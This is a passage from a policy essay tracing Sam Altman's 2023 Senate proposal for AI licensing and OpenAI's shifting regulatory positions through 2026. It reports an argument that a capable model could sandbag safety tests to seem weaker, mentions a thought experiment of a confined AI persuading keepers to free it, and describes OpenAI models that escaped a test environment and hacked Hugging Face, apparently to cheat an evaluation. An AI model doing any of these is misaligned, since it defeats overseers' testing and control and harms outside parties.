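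The complaint about harms is less convincing as a description of what the senators discussed. They asked mostly about elections, jobs, copyright, privacy and children. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, asked how well the models served people who speak languages other than English, and said most research on fairness had covered only English. Near the end, Altman himself said they had spent most of the time on current risks. He thought that was appropriate, but wanted them to discuss future risks as well.

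The complaint applies much better to the licence, which, as Altman described it to Hirono, would have addressed none of these problems. Montgomery told Welch that setting up an agency risked failing to hold companies accountable "for the harms that they're causing today". Congress can pass two laws, but its time is limited, and several senators at the hearing were still waiting for the national privacy law they had wanted for years.

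### A test that a dangerous model could pass

Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, took the danger seriously but thought Congress should wait. As far as he could tell, hardly anyone had worked out what a licensing system would look like. Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar at the University of Colorado, told him she was "a little perplexed" by the proposal, which didn't correspond to existing laws.

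Kaminski also saw a constitutional problem. American courts are very reluctant to let the government require permission before someone speaks, so they would probably strike down a law requiring a licence to generate political speech with AI. A licence to build a model is different, but Altman had suggested persuasion as one of his two capability thresholds, and an agency that tested models for their power to change people's beliefs would come close to regulating speech that the First Amendment protects.

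Lee's most serious objection was that a model could fool the tests. People who fear superhuman AI generally expect it to be good at deceiving humans. Such a model could pretend to be weaker and more benign than it was, and regulators would approve it. Tests could still catch a model that happened to know how to make a pathogen and had no reason to hide it. But they would be least reliable for the most capable models, which were the ones Altman wanted to license.

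Altman had made a similar point in 2015. After listing his safeguards, he wrote that he was not optimistic they would work for anything except accidental errors, because humans would always be the weak link. He referred readers to a thought experiment in which a confined AI talks its keepers into letting it out. He did not mention this doubt when he told Kennedy about the tests in 2023.

Marcus also explained to Blumenthal that a model may do well on a test because similar questions were in its training data, so outsiders who cannot see the data cannot tell what a good score means. Lee added that a model that is harmless alone could be dangerous as part of a larger system. Hobbyists were already building programs such as Auto-GPT, which used language models to make and carry out plans. These programs worked badly in May 2023, but even if they had worked well, a licence based on testing the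 model alone would not have covered them.

Lee preferred funding research into the harms and creating an agency to investigate weak computer security in power plants, pipelines and self-driving cars, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. Better security would help against human attackers as well as AI. The agency would not need to define a frontier model, but it would do little about a model that helped someone make a pathogen.

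### What each side would have to show

Under Yandle's theory, Altman could have both feared extinction and welcomed a barrier to rivals. Whatever his motives, the licence would have been just as high a barrier, and it might have stopped a dangerous model.

People who accuse Altman of bad faith need evidence that he did not believe his warning about AI, not just proof that OpenAI would have benefited from licensing. That evidence could be private messages that contradict the warning, or a habit of supporting rules only while they did not burden OpenAI. His defenders need an example of him backing a binding rule that would have hurt the company, and continuing to back it when it had a real chance of becoming law.

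Altman's motives would not settle whether Congress should have required a licence. Supporters would have to produce a test that a dangerous model would fail even if it adjusted its behaviour to pass, and opponents would have to show that the loss of competition outweighs the harm a licence would prevent. In May 2023 there was no bill to test either argument against.

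## What Altman and OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI should have gone on to support binding rules even if they hurt its own business if Altman was sincere, and only rules that burdened rivals if he was seeking an advantage for the company. Its later conduct is harder to interpret because companies tend to resist rules that would bind them soon and speak well of rules that might bind them later, whether or not they fear AI or want to hold back rivals.

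### Europe, Congress and California, 2023–24

Five weeks after the hearing, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act, citing documents that the European Commission had released under freedom of information rules. The Act puts heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In 2022, OpenAI argued that the Act should not class a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 as high-risk merely because a customer could use it in a risky way. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat such models as high-risk by default and included several changes OpenAI had proposed.

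OpenAI made this argument months before Altman testified, so he wasn't breaking a promise. He could also say that GPT-3 was far below any threshold he had in mind. But the European duties would have applied to products OpenAI was already selling, while the licence would have applied only to models it had not yet built. About a week after the hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he withdrew the remark within days. OpenAI seems to have been avoiding costs, which does little to support the view that Altman was sincere.

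That September, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a framework for legislation under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. This was stricter than the licensing Altman had described to Hirono, which would not have covered GPT-4. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke in favour of licensing at a hearing that month. Congress never voted on the framework, which would have been a good test of Altman's commitment to licensing.

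SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would not have needed a licence, but they would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, replied that Altman kept calling for regulation but opposed it when someone proposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

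OpenAI's opposition to the bill is strong evidence against the view that Altman sincerely wanted regulation. The bill exempted small developers much as he had asked, and Anthropic, which would have faced the same duties, decided that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Preferring federal law is a reasonable position, and Altman had first taken his proposal to Congress, but Congress was doing nothing. The opposition also doesn't fit neatly with the accusation that he wanted regulation to keep out smaller competitors, because a bill that exempted small firms would not have kept them out.

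### "Disastrous"

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It asked for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures and offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government in return. It also called the Chinese developer DeepSeek state-controlled and proposed restrictions on Chinese models. If the positioning reading is right, we would expect OpenAI to seek lighter rules for itself and heavier ones for a rival, but many people with no commercial stake also worried about the security of Chinese models.

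Altman returned to the Senate on May 8 to testify before the Commerce Committee. Its chair, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, asked how much it would hurt America's chances of winning the AI race to follow the EU in creating a heavy-handed process of prior government approval for AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous".

That contradicts the main point of the 2023 proposal, since a licence is a form of prior approval. Altman had never wanted approval for AI in general, and he could have opposed the heavy-handed process Cruz described while still favouring a narrow licence for the most dangerous models, but he did not mention any such exception. The comparison with Europe was also loose, because the AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get a government's permission before release.

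Altman may have changed his mind. He told the senators that some policy was good but that he now worried more about it going too far. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" at a hearing about the race with China. In 2023, the first danger he named to Welch was also that American industry would slow down. But his new view suited a new administration and a friendly committee, and Goldman noted that safety had almost disappeared from his testimony.

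The reversal also counts against the charge of regulatory capture, because a company that wanted licensing to keep out competitors should have kept asking for it. The best reply is that DeepSeek had changed the competition. An American licence would do little to stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, and it might slow OpenAI down.

In August 2025, OpenAI warned California governor Gavin Newsom about a "patchwork of state rules" (OpenAI, 2025). In its letter to him, the company asked the state to treat a frontier developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI already had commitments of this kind, so the arrangement would have spared it most new work. It also wanted exemptions for smaller developers.

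The bill at issue, SB 53, was a lighter successor to SB 1047, and Newsom signed it in September. OpenAI had served subpoenas on Encode, a three-person nonprofit that worked on the bill, and on its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, who accused the company of intimidation. Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with its competitors, according to Fortune (2025). The company was fighting Elon Musk in court at the time and suspected he was funding its critics. That may explain the subpoenas, but OpenAI had offered little evidence for the suspicion.

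### Approval without a law

At the start of June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government their models for testing for up to 30 days before full release. The process was voluntary, but Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and was about to join OpenAI, called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*.

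Ball cited two later events as evidence. The administration revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, because of security fears, and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 appeared to be going only to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Nobody knew what a developer had to do to win approval, and Ball thought even the administration didn't know. He expected officials to keep refusing approval until they had a safety standard, and most of the people who would write one were new to the subject.

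This arrangement had the main power of a licence but lacked the published standards and independent auditors that Altman had wanted in 2023. In its first month it held back two of the leading companies while developers of weaker models carried on, although critics in 2023 had expected prior approval to protect the leaders. Ball pointed out that each week of delay is expensive because developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up.

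Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that by July 9 OpenAI was moving ahead with a general release, and that Altman said the company had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials. Altman did not say what the changes were. OpenAI's size may have helped in these talks, since a startup without a chief executive whom officials want to meet would find that kind of negotiation harder.

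OpenAI had set out its own plan on June 2 in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, would eventually have to evaluate the most capable ones before their release. Large developers would hire outside auditors every year, protect their unreleased weights, report serious incidents and face penalties if they failed to comply. But CAISI's job would be "not to approve or block deployments". If it missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could still release the model.

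The plan keeps most of what Altman told Kennedy he wanted, except the agency's power to refuse approval, which he spent that week in Washington arguing against. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*, noted that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and that federal requirements could hurt profits if they slowed new models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, described his pitch as a request for "capacity to evaluate models rather than authority to block them".

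Some of the blueprint would have cost OpenAI money. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by Zvi, said it exceeded his expectations "a lot". It also contained things OpenAI had wanted for years. Congress would override state laws on the same risks, and federal agencies could use only frontier systems that had been through a recognised evaluation, which would favour companies with established ties to the testers. Altman could reasonably believe that a government able to block a model would block too many, and events later that month gave that view some support. But when Graham suggested a power to revoke licences, Altman had accepted it without hesitation. He has not explained why he came to believe that a government should be able to find a model dangerous but not stop its release.

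### Open models and the return of the capture charge

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. David Sacks replied that closer scrutiny of such models could amount to regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. His charge is stronger here than it was against the 2023 licence, because restrictions on open models would fall mainly on other companies, and those models had become serious competitors for paying customers.

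OpenAI's position was less hostile to open models than the headline suggests. A spokesperson said that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness", and the company has released two open-weight models of its own. It wanted openness within a national framework, but had not said how that would work. It was more definite about distillation, the training of one model on another's output, and wanted the government to treat it as a threat. Although the safety concern about published weights is real, a rule against distillation would directly protect OpenAI's investment. Advocates of open models feared that officials would use such a rule against independently built models.

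OpenAI also endorsed a Massachusetts safety bill that month, again preferring a weaker version than Anthropic, a company in much the same market position. Anthropic had backed a version that required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months and let the state's attorney general sue. OpenAI's version had neither provision. A week later, Altman told reporters in Washington that the federal government should be able to test models with new levels of capability, but he did not commit to mandatory vetting, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026).

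By then two of OpenAI's models had escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the company whose chief executive had attacked the licensing proposal in 2023. They were apparently looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. "We may have to slow the rate of AI development," Altman said afterwards. David Pearce, a former legislative coordinator for Louisiana regulators, took this as a request for protection in *Sam Altman got caught trespassing. His defense? ‘Please give me a monopoly’* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Citing Stigler, he predicted that rules to slow AI would "no doubt" bring enough paperwork to keep the current leaders ahead.

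Pearce based his argument on paperwork requirements that Altman had not proposed. If only the leading developers have to slow down, the others get a chance to catch up, but if every developer has to, the current ranking may last longer. Pearce had a stronger argument when he said that existing law could already make OpenAI pay for the damage.

Altman sounded quite different on David Senra's podcast the same month, where he criticised people so nervous about AI's risks that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* took this to mean that governments should not regulate AI. The words it quotes are compatible with rules for a few extreme dangers, but they show that his emphasis had shifted since 2023, when he urged a Senate subcommittee to make companies ask permission.

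### Asking to be regulated again

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor for serious incidents while training and testing their models, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

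This request is among the better evidence for sincerity because it was for binding rules, and SB 53's revenue cutoff meant that small developers would not have paid for them. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, warned of a "moat" if California later extended the rules to more companies, but he also thought the protections might be necessary.

A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI had already decided to pay for the safeguards after the hack, so a law requiring them would add little to its costs while making its large rivals spend the same. It also needed to reassure regulators and investors. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* pointed out that Hugging Face's chief executive had called eighteen days earlier for compulsory disclosure of such hacks.

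In September, Altman told Axios (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*) that close engagement with government safety institutes would matter more as models improved. The administration had just reviewed OpenAI's Astra model. Altman said the review was voluntary, "but we of course did it". He also said that after his 2023 testimony he had expected Congress to pass a basic framework, and he blamed its failure to do so on how fast the technology moved and how hard it is to get Congress to do big things. He did not mention that OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, or that he had since argued against the approval requirement he once proposed.

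On September 9, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The company endorsed four California bills the same day, including two on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that OpenAI also wanted "pre-deployment evaluation gates". That phrase could mean tests a model must pass or tests it must take but need not pass. In June, OpenAI had asked for the second kind.

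Less than a week later, Lehane backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment. The company endorsed only parts of the bill, but this was still a major shift from eighteen months earlier, when it had asked for relief from state laws. The hack could plausibly have prompted a real change of mind as well as a change of tactics.

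### The slowdown and the lawsuit

On September 12, Dario Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down together and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that they could discuss it. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Two days later, Altman wrote on X that he welcomed a federal framework but would not wait for legislation or a waiver. He said OpenAI now writes "explicit safety cases", or written arguments that the work is safe enough to go ahead, before any training run it expects to make its models much more capable (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). OpenAI was judging these safety cases itself, though an agency could have rejected them under the 2023 proposal.

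Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on September 18, calling the slowdown an illegal agreement among competitors. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the complaint relied mainly on the public statements of September 12 and a statement that senior employees of several labs had signed in July. The subscribers argued that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less. They accepted that each company could slow down by itself.

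The plaintiffs' accusation resembles the capture charge but describes a cartel, in which companies agree among themselves to restrain competition and need no regulator. They did not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American antitrust law generally protects such requests even when the rules would hurt competitors, so Altman's 2023 testimony would have been a weak basis for a similar suit. Public agreement with an essay is also fairly weak evidence of a deal. An actual slowdown would require some sacrifice from OpenAI, but a promise the company can drop at any time is weaker evidence of sincerity than support for a binding law.

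Altman gave his latest account of his position in October, when Politico asked how his view of new rules differed from Amodei's. He said "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, but not "the really catastrophic risk". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, contrasted this with Amodei's proposal for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which could block or reverse a model's release. Amodei's proposal is close to what Altman had asked the Senate for. The licence Altman proposed in 2023 was meant to prevent catastrophic risk, so his October answer does not explain why he no longer wants one.

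### Where licensing stands in law

No federal law requires a licence to build or release an AI model. The closest thing to a registration rule was President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order, which made developers report training runs above a compute threshold, along with safety test results, to the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025. Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with a bill that would make developers of advanced models go through an Energy Department testing programme before deployment, but Congress has not passed it.

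Congress was still deadlocked over AI legislation in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI was the most supportive of the companies following the Senate Commerce Committee's talks on a safety bill, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). By the end of September those talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, joined other executives at the White House in September to sign an agreement on voluntary standards.

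The states have gone further, though none of the three main laws requires a licence. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties and will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York also requires large frontier developers to register, an alternative to licensing that Altman had suggested to Congress in his written testimony.
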